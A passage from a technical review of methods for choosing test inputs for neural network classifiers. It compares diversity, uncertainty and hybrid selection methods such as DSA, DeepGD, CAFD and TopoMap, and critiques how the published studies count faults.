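The correlation alone does not show that a tester should choose the most diverse set available. Aghababaeyan and colleagues state that their results clearly support "devising input sets with maximum diversity", but say they did not study how to use the measures for selection. De Vita and colleagues cite the correlation as support for their hypothesis that selecting inputs by combinations of features is effective.

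The correlation does not justify searching for the test set with the highest diversity score, because the 60 random sets differ only modestly in diversity. Such a search will find a set far outside their range, where the relationship may weaken or reverse. Similarly, taller people tend to be better at basketball, but a coach who recruited only the tallest people in the country would end up with many who could barely play.

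A positive correlation between diversity and faults in random test sets may not hold for sets chosen to maximize diversity. Suppose a pool of 10,000 digits includes 1,000 slanted ones, many of which the model misclassifies for various reasons. Another 100 are extremely odd, each in its own way, but the model classifies them all correctly. A random set of 100 contains about ten slanted digits and one odd one, so differences in diversity between random sets come mostly from the slanted digits. Sets with more slanted digits are more diverse and expose more faults, which produces a positive correlation. But a search for maximum diversity could select all 100 odd digits and find no faults.

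This is more likely because the researchers discard mispredicted images that belong to no cluster when they count faults, and those images are often the most unusual ones. Selecting for diversity may favour these images, and each one uses up a label without adding to the count.

To find out whether maximising diversity works, researchers have to select sets for diversity and compare them with random sets of the same size.

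### Small models and missing replications

The experiment used small models, some of which were unusually inaccurate. Its LeNet-5 was 87.85% accurate on MNIST. Zhang and colleagues used a LeNet-5 that reached 98.68% on the same 10,000 test digits, so the network in the correlation study made about nine times as many errors. The other models' accuracies ranged from 82.93% to 88%.

Inaccurate models make this kind of experiment easier because every random set contains plenty of errors to count. With the better LeNet-5, a random set of 100 digits would contain one or two errors, and most sets would expose zero to two faults. Sixty such sets would include many ties, which would make even a real relationship hard to detect. Testers may therefore learn less from the correlation about well-trained models, whose remaining errors are rare and take more work to find.

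No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the experiment with new random sets and larger models. *Latent Space Class Dispersion* (2025) examines how mutation scores correlate with distance-based surprise coverage and with a measure based on how far inputs lie from the centre of their class. It compares original test data with difficult "corner case" data, so it cannot show whether the more diverse of two ordinary random sets exposes more faults.

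The closest thing to a replication is a selection experiment by Zhang and colleagues. They used images, film reviews and Android apps, though their models were also fairly small, with at most 19 million parameters. Test sets selected for geometric diversity exposed an average of 3.95 fault clusters across 30 settings, and random sets exposed 4.01.

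## Selecting a fixed number of tests: diversity, uncertainty and both

A tester who can label only 100 inputs could choose the ones the model seems most likely to get wrong, a varied set, or some mixture of the two. In most experiments that compare these choices on the same models, selecting for likely errors beats selecting for variety by a wide margin. Researchers still disagree about how much diversity adds to a method that already selects for likely errors.

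### Directed testing

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Diversity in Deep Neural Network Testing*, argue that researchers were wrong to borrow the idea of input diversity from conventional software testing. Varied inputs suit a large program because a bug could be anywhere in it. A tester looking for one particular kind of bug does better with directed testing, which favours inputs that come close to triggering that bug. Wang and colleagues regard classifier testing as directed because the tester is always looking for an input that the model misclassifies.

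Their margin score measures how close an input comes to this. It uses the logits, which are the raw class scores that go into softmax. If the correct class of an image *x* is *i*, and *f*ⱼ(*x*) is the logit for class *j*,

margin(*x*) = the largest value of *f*ⱼ(*x*) − *f*ᵢ(*x*) over all classes *j* other than *i*

Suppose a picture of a seven has a logit of 8 for "seven", 5 for "four" and less for everything else. Its margin is 5 − 8 = −3. A small rotation might change the two logits to 6 and 5.5, which raises the margin to −0.5. If the logits become 4 and 6, the margin is +2 and the model misreads the digit.

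The score needs the correct label, so it cannot pick tests from an unlabelled pool. Wang and colleagues instead start with labelled images and alter them in ways that leave the label unchanged, such as shifting, zooming, rotating or blurring. In each of five rounds, their program keeps the altered copy with the highest score and alters it again. For comparison, they ran the same procedure with a diversity rule, which keeps the copy whose internal activity differs most from that of the original image. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, their model classified 67.73% of the unaltered test images correctly. Its accuracy on the selected copies was far lower:

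| Rule for choosing a copy | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin score | 3.10% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Difference in a middle layer | 7.33% | 0.92% | 0.77% |
| Difference in the logits | 4.77% | 0.33% | 0.23% |

The gap was much wider for distortions too faint for a person to notice. Wang and colleagues calculated damaging distortions directly from gradients, which measure how the margin responds to a small change in each pixel. After three rounds, this method was nearly ten times as effective as the diversity rules, which found hardly any errors.

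The margin rule was almost certain to do best in the comparison using ordinary alterations, because it in effect checks the model's answers against the known labels. Its score is above zero exactly when the model is wrong, so if any of the copies fails, the rule picks one that does. The diversity rules compare each copy with its own original, which does not measure the variety of a test set. They could, for example, select ten crossed sevens with the same rotation.

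Wang and colleagues count misclassified images and do not group them by cause. After five rounds, all three rules had found a failing copy of more than 99% of the images, and a single weakness, such as poor handling of rotation, could account for thousands of these failures. Their argument works for a tester who wants any failures, but one who wants distinct faults has many unknown targets, much like someone searching a large program for bugs. Wang and colleagues accept that diversity may be useful for other goals, such as finding groups of people for whom a model performs badly.

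### Fifteen methods in 30 settings

Zhang and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of methods for choosing tests from an unlabelled pool. They tried 15 methods, including random selection, in 30 settings, each pairing a model with a pool. Thirteen pools are ordinary test sets, and the other 17 contain shifted data, such as blurred digits, adversarial examples, or Android apps from later years than the training data. In every setting they selected 50, 100, 150 and 200 inputs and averaged the number of mispredicted inputs, so the highest possible score is 125.

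The model is a classifier in 22 of the 30 settings and predicts a steering angle, a regression task, in the other eight. The Gini score and four other methods need class probabilities, so they have results only for classification. Their published averages are hard to compare with those of methods tested on all 30 settings, because steering models produce far more clusters. Geometric diversity and random selection were almost level, averaging about four clusters each over all 30 settings and 2.73 and 2.74 respectively over the 22 classification settings.

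The best method for classification was distance-based surprise adequacy, or DSA, with an average of 10.16 clusters. Jinhan Kim, Robert Feldt and Shin Yoo introduced it in 2019. It compares an input with the training data by the activity that each produces inside the model:

DSA(*x*) = *a* ÷ *b*

Here *a* is the distance from *x* to the nearest training input of the class that the model predicts for *x*, and *b* is the distance from that training input to the nearest training input of any other class. An ordinary four might lie 2 units from the nearest training four, which is 4 units from the nearest training image of another digit, so its DSA is 0.5. A crossed seven that the model misclassifies as a four might lie 6 units from the nearest training four. If *b* is again 4, its DSA is 1.5. The tester labels the inputs with the highest DSA first.

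DSA can catch confident mistakes that the Gini score misses, because an input may be far from the training examples of its predicted class even when the model gives that class a probability of 99%. But DSA needs the training data and access to the model's internals. Like the Gini score, it scores each input separately and does nothing to avoid repeats.

### Where DSA's lead comes from

Splitting the classification results by type of data shows that DSA's lead over Gini comes almost entirely from the Android apps. Each cell gives the average number of mispredictions, followed by the average number of clusters:

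| Data | Random | Geometric diversity | Gini | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (7 settings) | 14.1 / 3.0 | 14.1 / 2.9 | 70.4 / 12.0 | 85.5 / 11.8 |
| Android apps (7) | 5.4 / 1.7 | 6.1 / 1.9 | 42.7 / 6.8 | 112.8 / 17.5 |
| Film reviews (8) | 25.7 / 3.5 | 25.7 / 3.3 | 63.7 / 2.7 | 115.6 / 2.3 |
| All classification (22) | 15.6 / 2.7 | 15.8 / 2.7 | 59.1 / 6.9 | 105.1 / 10.2 |

On the apps, DSA found about two and a half times as many mispredictions and clusters as Gini. It found more faults because it found more errors, and the errors were no more varied than Gini's. Shared features may also have helped, because DSA relies on the model's internal activity and the app clusters come from activity inside DeepDrebin, the model under test in six of the seven Android settings. But they cannot be the whole explanation, because DSA also found more clusters than Gini (13.75 versus 7) in the one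 setting with a different model.

The ranking reverses on the film reviews. In setting 10, DSA found 123 mispredicted reviews in only two clusters, while geometric diversity found 21 in 4.5 clusters. Counting each cluster as one fault, a tester who chose DSA would have had about six times as many failures to examine but found fewer than half as many faults.

A similar reversal occurred on images. When half of the digits were adversarial examples, the network mispredicted every test that DSA picked, but those tests covered only 6.75 clusters. Random selection produced half as many mispredictions but covered 11.25 clusters.

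These cases show that repeatedly selecting the same kind of error is harmful. They are weaker evidence for diversity itself, because random selection avoids the problem equally well. Random selection found 4 clusters in setting 10, close to geometric diversity's 4.5, and slightly more clusters than geometric diversity over all the review settings.

DAT did best on the reviews, averaging 7.1 clusters. It separates inputs that resemble the training data from those that don't, then picks the most uncertain of the familiar ones and a random selection of the unfamiliar ones. With budgets of 500 to 1,000 reviews, it found 193 mispredictions in about 17 clusters, while DSA found 610 in fewer than three. Zhang and colleagues do not explain this advantage. Random selection, which draws from all the inputs, found fewer than three clusters with the same budgets, so combining two ways of choosing may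 not be why DAT's errors are more varied.

For the steering models, Zhang and colleagues recommend neuron coverage, which they class as a diversity measure. It found an average of 11.9 clusters, compared with 7.5 for random selection and 7.3 for geometric diversity. It also found 66 mispredictions, compared with 38 for random selection, so the method that found more faults again found more errors. For classifiers, neuron coverage found an average of 2.2 clusters, slightly fewer than random selection.

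### Problems with the cluster counts

The impossible counts for one Android model come from setting 8, and two more rows in the preprint's tables cannot be right. Setting 18 includes a count of −0.75 clusters, and setting 30 has the same cluster counts as setting 27 for all 15 methods, although the two settings use different reviews. Leaving out settings 8 and 30, which are both classification settings, changes the averages little. Random selection then averages 2.6 clusters, geometric diversity 2.7, Gini 7.3 and DSA 10.3.

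A less obvious problem is that Aghababaeyan and colleagues find the clusters once for each model, while Zhang and colleagues may have clustered the mispredictions of each selected set separately. Their description allows either reading, but some of their counts are hard to explain unless they clustered each set separately. With LeNet-5 on the ordinary MNIST digits, sets chosen for geometric diversity contained 2.75 mispredictions on average but only 0.25 clusters. On the 2018 Android apps, sets chosen for their standard deviation contained four mispredictions and no clusters. If the clusters had been found once for each model, and one misprediction from a cluster were enough to count it, nearly all of these mispredictions would have to be noise.

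If each set was clustered separately, a fault would count only when the set contained several similar failures. Four mispredictions with four different causes would count as no faults, which would penalise a method for producing the variety that diversity is meant to produce. The tie between geometric diversity and random selection would then be weak evidence about which finds more distinct faults.

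The misprediction counts don't have this problem, and they show that selecting for geometric diversity alone found about as many errors as random selection. In classification, the averages were 15.8 and 15.6. The search may have been too weak to produce unusually diverse sets. The paper leaves the details of the search to its code repository, but if it compared only a limited number of random candidates, the sets it chose would have been only slightly more diverse than average.

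The retraining results are another reason for caution about DSA. Its sets had the most mispredictions and the most clusters, yet retraining on them lowered accuracy by an average of 0.28 percentage points. Retraining on sets chosen for geometric diversity raised it by 4.31 points. The worst losses came from the Android apps, where Zhang and colleagues retrained the model on the selected apps alone. A set consisting almost entirely of the model's mistakes is a poor substitute for its training data, so this setup put DSA at a disadvantage. Still, the set with the most faults may not be the best one for a tester who plans to reuse the labelled inputs for training.

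### DeepGD's search for uncertain and varied sets

DeepGD combines the two aims. Aghababaeyan and colleagues designed it to find a set of inputs with a high average Gini score, so that many of them fail, and high geometric diversity, so that the failures have different causes. A pool of 10,000 images has about 10²⁴² possible subsets of 100, far too many to check. DeepGD therefore uses a genetic algorithm called NSGA-II, which breeds better sets from existing ones:

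1. The program starts with 700 random sets of the required size.
2. It takes two sets, sorts each by Gini score, and cuts both at a random point. With sets of 100 and a cut at 40, a new set gets the 40 most uncertain inputs from one parent and the 60 most uncertain from the other. A second new set gets the remainder. Random inputs replace any duplicates.
3. It replaces some weak inputs. In a set of 100, it finds the two with the lowest Gini scores, works out how much the set's diversity would change without each of them, and swaps the one that contributes less for a random input.
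4. It keeps the best sets and returns to step 2, for 300 generations in all.

When tests are selected for both diversity and uncertainty, there is usually no single best set. One set beats another only if it scores at least as high on both measures and higher on one. The sets that no other set beats form the Pareto front, which ranges from very uncertain but repetitive sets to very diverse sets of inputs that the model may classify well. DeepGD picks the set on the front that is closest to an ideal point, which combines the highest diversity and the highest average Gini score found on the front.

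The published formula for this distance does not rescale the two scores. With ten classes, average Gini scores can differ by at most 0.9, whereas the logarithms of geometric diversity can differ by several units. Unless the program rescales the scores first, the final choice will heavily favour diversity, though most of the candidates should already be uncertain after step 2.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested DeepGD on the same six combinations of model and dataset as in their correlation study. The table shows fault detection rates averaged over the six. MaxP is another uncertainty score, equal to 1 minus the probability of the predicted class. ATS, or adaptive test selection, selects inputs one at a time, favouring uncertain inputs whose output probabilities differ from those of inputs already selected.

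| Method | 100 tests | 300 tests | 500 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 11.8% | 20.7% | 30.8% |
| DSA | 30.2% | 42.5% | 56.2% |
| Gini | 42.3% | 53.7% | 67.8% |
| ATS | 42.5% | 54.0% | 66.5% |
| MaxP | 44.2% | 55.8% | 70.2% |
| DeepGD | 47.3% | 58.2% | 72.0% |

DeepGD was first or tied for first in all 18 combinations of model, dataset and test-set size. Its detection rate was also stable, with a standard deviation of at most about two percentage points over ten runs.

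Most of the improvement over random selection comes from uncertainty. For the 12-layer network on CIFAR-10, 100 random tests detected 14% of the possible faults, 100 tests chosen by Gini score detected 54%, and DeepGD detected 59%. Uncertainty alone therefore accounted for 40 of the 45 percentage points that DeepGD gained over random selection. With 100 tests, DeepGD's average lead over the second-best method that needs no access to the model's internals was only two percentage points.

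The choice of uncertainty score can matter as much as adding diversity. For LeNet-1 on MNIST with 100 tests, Gini detected 28% of the faults, while MaxP, which also has no diversity component, detected 41%. DeepGD, which does include diversity, detected 42%.

### Is the extra gain really due to diversity?

DeepGD's small lead depends on the details of the search. Before the main experiment, Aghababaeyan and colleagues tried four versions with simpler ways of combining or changing sets. All four had the same two aims, but on CIFAR-10 they detected 49% to 54% of the faults, no more than Gini alone. The final version detected almost 60%. The researchers chose it using two of the six combinations on which they later compared DeepGD with other methods, so its results on those two may be slightly inflated.

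The study also does not run the search with diversity alone or uncertainty alone, which would show how much each aim contributes.

Another concern is that DeepGD selects tests using the same VGG-16 features that define the fault clusters, which may explain part of its lead. ATS also combines uncertainty with diversity but does not use those features, and its average detection rates are almost the same as Gini's. This is consistent with the concern, but it could also mean that the output probabilities ATS uses are a poor guide to variety. For example, if the model splits its probability evenly between four and seven for both a crossed seven and a smudged seven, ATS cannot tell them apart.

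The retraining results are better evidence for diversity because they do not depend on the clusters. The researchers added 300 selected images to each model's training data and measured its accuracy on rotated, blurred and otherwise altered copies of the test images. DeepGD's selections achieved an average of 38% of the gain from retraining on all the altered copies, compared with 32% for ATS, 31% for MaxP and 30% for Gini. DeepGD came first on all six combinations. Models appear to learn more from varied mistakes than from repetitive ones, as one would expect if varied mistakes have more causes.

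### How other hybrids avoid repeats

DeepGD takes between 200 and 850 seconds to choose its tests, and Gini takes about five. That is a small price next to the cost of labelling, but the search becomes much slower on large collections such as ImageNet. Later methods look for cheaper ways to combine the two aims, and some do very little to remove repeats:

| Method | How it looks for errors | How it avoids repeats |
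|---|---|---|
| DATIS | Disagreement with nearby training examples | Drops selected inputs that lie close together |
| SETS | Uncertainty score | Takes one input from each of many small groups |
| RTS | Sorts inputs into suspicious, probably correct and noise | Ranks inputs within each group using a score based on output probabilities |
| GTS | Disagreement with the labels suggested by neighbouring inputs | Removes noisy and highly redundant inputs |
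| Concept-based selection | Gap between the two highest probabilities | Favours sets that contain a wide range of concepts |
| CAFD | A small model trained to predict errors | No separate step |

*Distance-Aware Test Input Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced DATIS, which scores a test input's uncertainty using the labels of the closest training inputs, giving nearer ones more weight. The score is the support for the strongest alternative class divided by the support for the predicted class. Suppose the model classifies a crossed seven as a four, but sevens make up 80% of the weighted neighbours and fours 20%. The score is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, however confident the model is. A clear four with 90% support for "four" and 5% for "nine" scores about 0.06.

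DATIS then measures the distances among the inputs it has selected and removes those that may expose the same fault. Li and colleagues report that DATIS significantly outperformed 15 other methods on eight combinations of model and data.

SETS limits the computation needed to measure diversity. As Abbasishahkoo and colleagues describe it, a tester who can label 100 inputs keeps the 300 most uncertain ones, sorts them by uncertainty and divides them into 100 groups of three. SETS then selects one input from each group based on its uncertainty and how much it adds to the diversity of the set. If ten crossed sevens have the same uncertainty score and appear together in the ranking, they fill two or three whole groups, so SETS must select at least two or three of them but can avoid most of the rest. SETS is fast, but Abbasishahkoo and colleagues found that discarding so many inputs at the start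 made its selections less effective for improving a model.

Their own method uses concept-based diversity, which is the entropy of the phrases that describe a set's images, with ten phrases for each image:

diversity = −Σ *p*꜀ log₂ *p*꜀

where *p*꜀ is the share of all the phrases in the set that are phrase *c*. Four phrases with equal shares give a score of 2. If one phrase has 85% and the other three have 5% each, the score falls to 0.85. The method first selects a small number of inputs by uncertainty, ideally 5% to 20% of the labelling budget, and then uses concept diversity to choose the rest.

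On ImageNet, the resulting sets improved the retrained model by 5.7 percentage points more than the next-best method's sets, averaged over several budgets. The researchers did not count the faults that the sets exposed, so this is evidence about retraining rather than fault finding. The measure would also miss any difference that the phrases do not describe, such as the difference between crossed and plain sevens if no phrase mentions a crossbar.

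### CAFD and its competitors

CAFD, by the same researchers, is the strongest of the recent methods for finding faults. It trains a simple statistical model, a logistic regression, to predict whether the model under test will get an input wrong. The predictor uses the model's outputs, its Gini score, the support of nearby training examples, and a new measure called the concept failure ratio:

concept failure ratio = misclassified training images with the concept ÷ all training images with the concept

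If 200 training images show snow and the model gets 30 of them wrong, the ratio for snow is 0.15. CAFD collects the ratios for each test image's ten closest concepts, so an image with many high-ratio concepts ranks higher. The ratios reflect only mistakes on the training data, which could be a weakness for a network that has fitted that data so well that it makes few.

Abbasishahkoo and colleagues compared CAFD with five other methods on three datasets, using fault clusters. The results below are for labelling budgets of 1% and 10% of each test set:

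| Dataset and budget | CAFD | DATIS | Gini | RTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 100 images | 75% | 68% | 61% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 images | 96% | 92% | 87% | 86% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 images | 78% | 68% | 68% | 63% |
| CIFAR-100, 1,000 images | 71% | 59% | 63% | 57% |
| ImageNet, 500 images | 81% | 75% | 76% | 66% |
| ImageNet, 5,000 images | 60% | 52% | 53% | 49% |

CAFD came first at all six budgets on all three datasets. The paper gives its average improvement as 18.3%, measured as a share of the faults that the second-best method missed. For example, a rise from 68% to 75% counts as 22% because it closes 7 points of a 32-point gap. CAFD's average lead over the second-best method is about five percentage points.

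These results weaken the claim that diversity explains the success of hybrid methods. CAFD scores every input separately, as Gini does, and selects those with the highest scores, so it could select ten crossed sevens. RTS does include diversity, but it did not detect more faults than Gini at any of the 18 combinations of dataset and budget. It took 29 hours to rank the ImageNet test images, compared with less than two minutes for Gini and 14 minutes for CAFD.

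The comparison may be unfair to DATIS. The paper describes only DATIS's uncertainty score and takes every method's tests from the top of a ranked list, so the experiment may have left out the step that removes similar inputs. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues excluded DeepGD because of the computation it requires, so the two methods with the best published detection rates have not been compared on the same models.

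### Why the studies disagree

A method can expose more distinct faults by finding more errors or by selecting fewer tests that expose the same fault. Published detection rates combine these two effects, and a rough calculation shows that finding more errors could easily account for the differences on image data.

If the 12-layer network's 187 clusters of mispredictions were equal in size, about 64 images drawn at random from them would expose 54 clusters, which is Gini's result with 100 tests, and about 71 would expose 59, which is DeepGD's result. Seven extra mispredictions would therefore explain DeepGD's whole lead, even if its errors were no more varied than Gini's. The same calculation for CAFD on CIFAR-10, where the model has 319 clusters, gives 85 mispredictions for CAFD and 68 for Gini. Neither paper prints the actual numbers of mispredictions, although those for DeepGD are in its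 online materials. Real clusters vary in size, so the true figures would differ somewhat, but the calculation shows that a higher detection rate does not by itself mean less repetition.

Repeated failures from the same fault matter more when a model has few faults relative to the number of failures that a method finds. On the film reviews, almost all the tests that DSA selected were errors, yet they covered only about two clusters, so finding errors more accurately would have gained almost nothing. On CIFAR-10, there were 187 or 319 possible faults and only 100 tests, so most new errors were likely to expose a new fault. This would explain why error-seeking methods look so good on image collections and so poor on the reviews, although the reviews' coarse clusters probably exaggerate the contrast.

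The model's accuracy also affects the result. Zhang and colleagues' LeNet-5 makes so few errors on the ordinary MNIST digits that a varied set of tests contains hardly any repeated faults for diversity to prevent, whereas Gini found 51 errors in the same setting. Every method finds errors more easily in the less accurate models that Aghababaeyan and colleagues used, but selecting by uncertainty still does much better than random selection.

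The two studies also seem to disagree about DSA, which never beat Gini in Aghababaeyan and colleagues' 18 comparisons but was the best method in Zhang and colleagues' classification results. The conflict mostly disappears on images, because DSA and Gini exposed nearly the same number of clusters on Zhang and colleagues' digits. DSA's success with Android apps may not carry over to photographs.

A tester can often tell partway through labelling whether diversity will help. If the first 30 failures from an uncertainty ranking look alike and nearly all confuse the same two classes, labelling more top-ranked inputs will probably reveal more failures of the same kind, so it makes sense to skip inputs that closely resemble those already labelled. If the failures already differ, skipping near-duplicates will change little, and a better error predictor will probably help more.

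## Covering regions of a latent or feature space

A test set with a high diversity score can still miss whole kinds of input, and the score does not show which ones. Region coverage is meant to identify them. The tester divides the space of inputs into regions and computes the share that contain at least one test, so every empty region is a specific gap to fill. As Guo and colleagues describe, this kind of testing assumes that exploring more of a model's behaviour makes errors more likely to turn up. The evidence so far is discouraging. In Aghababaeyan and colleagues' random test sets, covering more data clusters was not associated with more faults, though those clusters were only one way to define the regions.

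### Combinations of latent variables

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023), in *Input Distribution Coverage*, define the regions with a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image into a few numbers, called latent variables, and the decoder rebuilds the image from them. Training also pushes the values of each variable towards a bell curve centred on 0. One of their VAEs reduces the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit to six variables. On dSprites, a dataset of simple white shapes on a black background, five variables appear to correspond to horizontal position, vertical position, size, rotation and shape. For photographs, people usually can't tell what a given variable represents.

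A model may cope with slanted digits and with faint digits but fail on digits that are both, so combinations of values matter. Covering all of them is hopeless. One VAE for CIFAR-10 photographs has 63 useful variables, and dividing each into 20 intervals gives 20⁶³ combinations, a number with 82 digits. Testers of conventional software face the same problem with configuration settings, and they often settle for covering every combination of any two or three settings. With *k* variables, *m* intervals per variable and groups of *t* variables, the number of combinations to cover is

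C(*k*, *t*) × *m*ᵗ

where C(*k*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* variables from *k*. Suppose there are three variables (slant, stroke thickness and crossbar length) with four intervals each, and the tester wants to cover pairs. There are three pairs of variables and 4² = 16 combinations for each pair, which makes 48. Every test covers three of them, one for each pair of variables, so the tester needs at least 16 tests.

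Sixteen tests are also enough to cover every pair of intervals. With each variable's intervals numbered from 0 to 3, the tests use each of the 16 combinations of slant and thickness once, and the crossbar interval is the remainder when slant plus thickness is divided by 4. Covering every combination of all three variables would take 64 tests. Sixteen random tests would cover only about 31 of the 48 pairs, if all intervals are equally likely.

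Dola and colleagues compute the coverage of a real test set in five steps:

1. A separate detector discards inputs that do not resemble the training data.
2. The encoder converts each remaining input into latent variables, and the program ignores variables that hardly change from one input to another.
3. The program discards inputs whose latent vectors are extremely short or long, because such vectors are very improbable under the bell curves.
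4. It replaces each value with its interval. The intervals are narrow near 0 and wide at the ends, so that each has the same probability.
5. It divides the number of combinations that the tests cover by the number that realistic inputs could cover.

Most of their experiments used 20 intervals and groups of three variables. With these settings and the six-variable VAE, the 10,000 MNIST test images cover 59% of the combinations. Any three variables have 20³ = 8,000 combinations and each test covers one of them, so full coverage takes roughly 8,000 tests, and 100 tests cannot cover much more than 1%. A tester who can label only a small number of inputs would need wider intervals, or pairs instead of triples.

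The measure does respond to variety. On dSprites, Dola and colleagues added either images with a feature value the set lacked, such as a new shape, or about nine times as many images with values it already contained. The smaller, more varied addition raised coverage more in 585 of 750 comparisons. The exception was rotation, probably because a square looks the same after a quarter turn.

### Coverage and the number of errors

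Dola and colleagues built test sets of increasing size to link coverage to faults. For one latent variable, they started with the test images in its lowest interval and added the images from one interval at a time until they had the whole test set. They repeated this for the other variables. The rank correlation between coverage and the number of mispredicted images was between 0.99 and 1 for every model and VAE they tried, including ImageNet models.

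This result was almost inevitable, because each set contains all of the previous one and adds to it. The researchers also count mispredicted images instead of faults. The experiment does show that errors kept appearing as they added intervals, so the mispredictions are spread across the latent space instead of being concentrated in one part of it.

Another of their experiments compares sets that do not contain each other. They split the test images in two and measured the coverage of each part and the share of DeepCrime mutants it killed:

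| Test set | Coverage | Mutants killed |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digits leaning left | 36% | 100% |
| MNIST, digits leaning right | 33% | 93% |
| MNIST, all | 59% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST, footwear and bags | 25% | 92% |
| Fashion-MNIST, clothing | 37% | 81% |
| Fashion-MNIST, all | 57% | 100% |

Dola and colleagues conclude that mutation testing is much less sensitive to variety than their measure is. They expected this, because DeepCrime's defects do not target particular features. The result could also mean that coverage is a poor guide to how many defects a test set exposes. The 6,000 clothing images outnumber the 4,000 images of footwear and bags and have higher coverage, but they kill fewer mutants. Two pairs of test sets are too few to show which interpretation is right, and the study has no comparison between sets of equal size with different coverage.

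### CIT4DNN and rare inputs

A VAE can also generate tests for the parts of the latent space that existing tests miss. In a small dSprites example, three tests covered 11 of 20 single intervals. Dola and colleagues picked two points in the latent space that together covered the other nine and used the decoder to turn them into images.

*CIT4DNN*, by Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, builds whole test sets on this principle. Combinatorial testing uses a covering array, a table with one row per test in which every required combination appears at least once. The 16 tests in the example with 48 pairs form such an array. If each row describes a point in the latent space, a generative model can produce an image for it. Dola's doctoral thesis, *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models*, reports that the generated tests reach 100% coverage, as expected of a method designed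 to cover every combination.

CIT4DNN can also target rare inputs by restricting the geometry of the latent space. With five latent variables, each following a standard normal distribution, most latent vectors have a length of about 2, and 99.99% have a length between 0.25 and 5.22. Vectors near either end of that range correspond to combinations that the training data almost never contains. Dola and colleagues report that CIT4DNN is more effective than existing methods at finding rare inputs that make models fail, and that its tests are more varied.

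Selection from a pool cannot do the same. If a combination occurs once in 100,000 images, a pool of 10,000 probably does not contain it, whatever measure of diversity the tester uses. But several rare failures may still have a single cause, and inputs this unusual will seldom arise in daily use. Whether such inputs are worth testing depends on how much harm a rare failure would do.

### DeepHyperion's map of named features

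Latent variables rarely have names, so a developer who finds an empty region learns little about what is missing. *DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Riccio and colleagues, 2021) instead uses features that people choose and understand, such as the brightness and slant of a handwritten digit, or the greatest distance between a simulated self-driving car and the centre of its lane. The features form the axes of a map, and the tool divides each axis into intervals to make a grid of cells.

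DeepHyperion fills the map using illumination search. It alters an existing input, measures the features of the result to find its cell, and runs the model on it. If the cell is empty, it stores the new input. Otherwise, it keeps whichever input is closer to making the model fail. Suppose a cell holds a seven to which the model gives a probability of 60% for "seven" and 35% for "four", a gap of 25 percentage points. A new seven in the same cell that gets 50% and 48% would replace it, and a seven that the model classifies as a four would replace either. Because each cell stores only one input, the test set cannot fill up with nearly identical crossed sevens.

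The finished map shows which cells the search filled and which of them contain a failure. Zohdinasab and co-authors later improved the search in DeepHyperion-CS, which exposed significantly more failures than the original for five of six combinations of features. It was up to 65% more efficient at finding failures and exploring the map. Its generated inputs also filled up to three times as many cells as the original training data, so they covered many combinations of features absent from that data.

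The number of failing cells is a better guide to distinct faults than the number of mispredictions, but it can be too high or too low. If a model misclassifies all very faint digits, every faint cell will fail, regardless of slant, and one fault will be counted many times. Two faults that occur in the same cell will be counted once, because the search discards one of the inputs. The count also depends on the grid. Halving the width of every interval on a two-dimensional map could quadruple the number of failing cells without any change to the model.

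The method takes considerable human effort, because someone who knows the subject has to identify the features that matter and work out how to measure each one. The tool also needs a generator with adjustable settings so that it can steer inputs towards particular cells. De Vita and colleagues wanted to compare their own method with DeepHyperion on six datasets, but the current version of DeepHyperion could run on only one of them, MNIST.

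### TopoMap and its human study

De Vita and colleagues designed TopoMap to avoid this manual work. It compresses the inputs with a standard technique such as principal component analysis, then groups them into regions with a standard clustering program. The many possible combinations of technique and program can produce very different maps, so TopoMap uses a neural network in place of a human judge to choose among them.

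For each candidate map, the network learns to predict which region an input belongs to. TopoMap then measures how accurately the network separates each pair of regions on unseen inputs, and uses the lowest accuracy as the map's score. If the network separates the three pairs in a three-region map with accuracies of 100%, 58% and 50%, the map scores 50%. TopoMap selects the map with the highest score. On MNIST, the selected map had 90 regions and scored 94%.

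A high score does not mean that the regions are natural groups. If a program cut a continuous range of digit slants at 10 degrees, a network could learn to tell which side of the cut most digits fell on, even though nothing changes at 10 degrees. The winning MNIST map has a Silhouette score of only 0.07, so its regions are barely separated. De Vita and colleagues accept that their score does not guarantee meaningful regions. Their method for choosing the number of regions also uses the correct labels, so a tester with a completely unlabelled pool could not use it unchanged.

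To test whether people's judgments match the network's, the researchers recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk and collected 80 valid questionnaires, half about MNIST and half about CIFAR-10. In each task, a participant saw 15 example images from each of two regions and sorted new images between them. The tasks ranged from pairs of regions that were easy for the network to distinguish to pairs that were hard.

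On MNIST, the correlation between human accuracy and the network's accuracy was 0.74, and participants rated pairs as more difficult when the network was less accurate on them. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.35, just short of statistical significance, and participants' difficulty ratings were almost unrelated to the network's accuracy. Most CIFAR-10 participants (83%) said they had sorted by the subject of the picture, whereas TopoMap had grouped largely by appearance, for example putting horses against dark backgrounds in one region and horses in bright open air in another. The network is therefore a reasonable substitute for a person on simple digits, but the study gives little support for using it as one on photographs.

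### Regions chosen after seeing the mutants

De Vita and colleagues' figures for killing mutants (100% with about 9% of the inputs, against 65% for random selections) are averages over six datasets that differ greatly:

| Data | Regions | Share of inputs selected | Chance that a random selection kills the mutant |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 90 | 2.5% | 42% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 40 | 5.0% | 74% |
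| Recordings of speakers | 40 | 3.6% | 49% |
| Reuters news articles | 138 | 10.1% | 41% |
| Udacity road images | 9 | 30.3% | 88% |
| Synthetic images of eyes | 27 | 4.0% | 99% |

De Vita and colleagues drew the regions without using the mutants, but they used the mutants to choose which regions to include. For each mutant, they identified the contributors, which are the inputs that its 20 trained copies mispredict more often than 20 copies of the original do. They ranked the regions by their share of contributors and added them in that order until the mutant was dead. The 100% result therefore holds "by construction", as they acknowledge.

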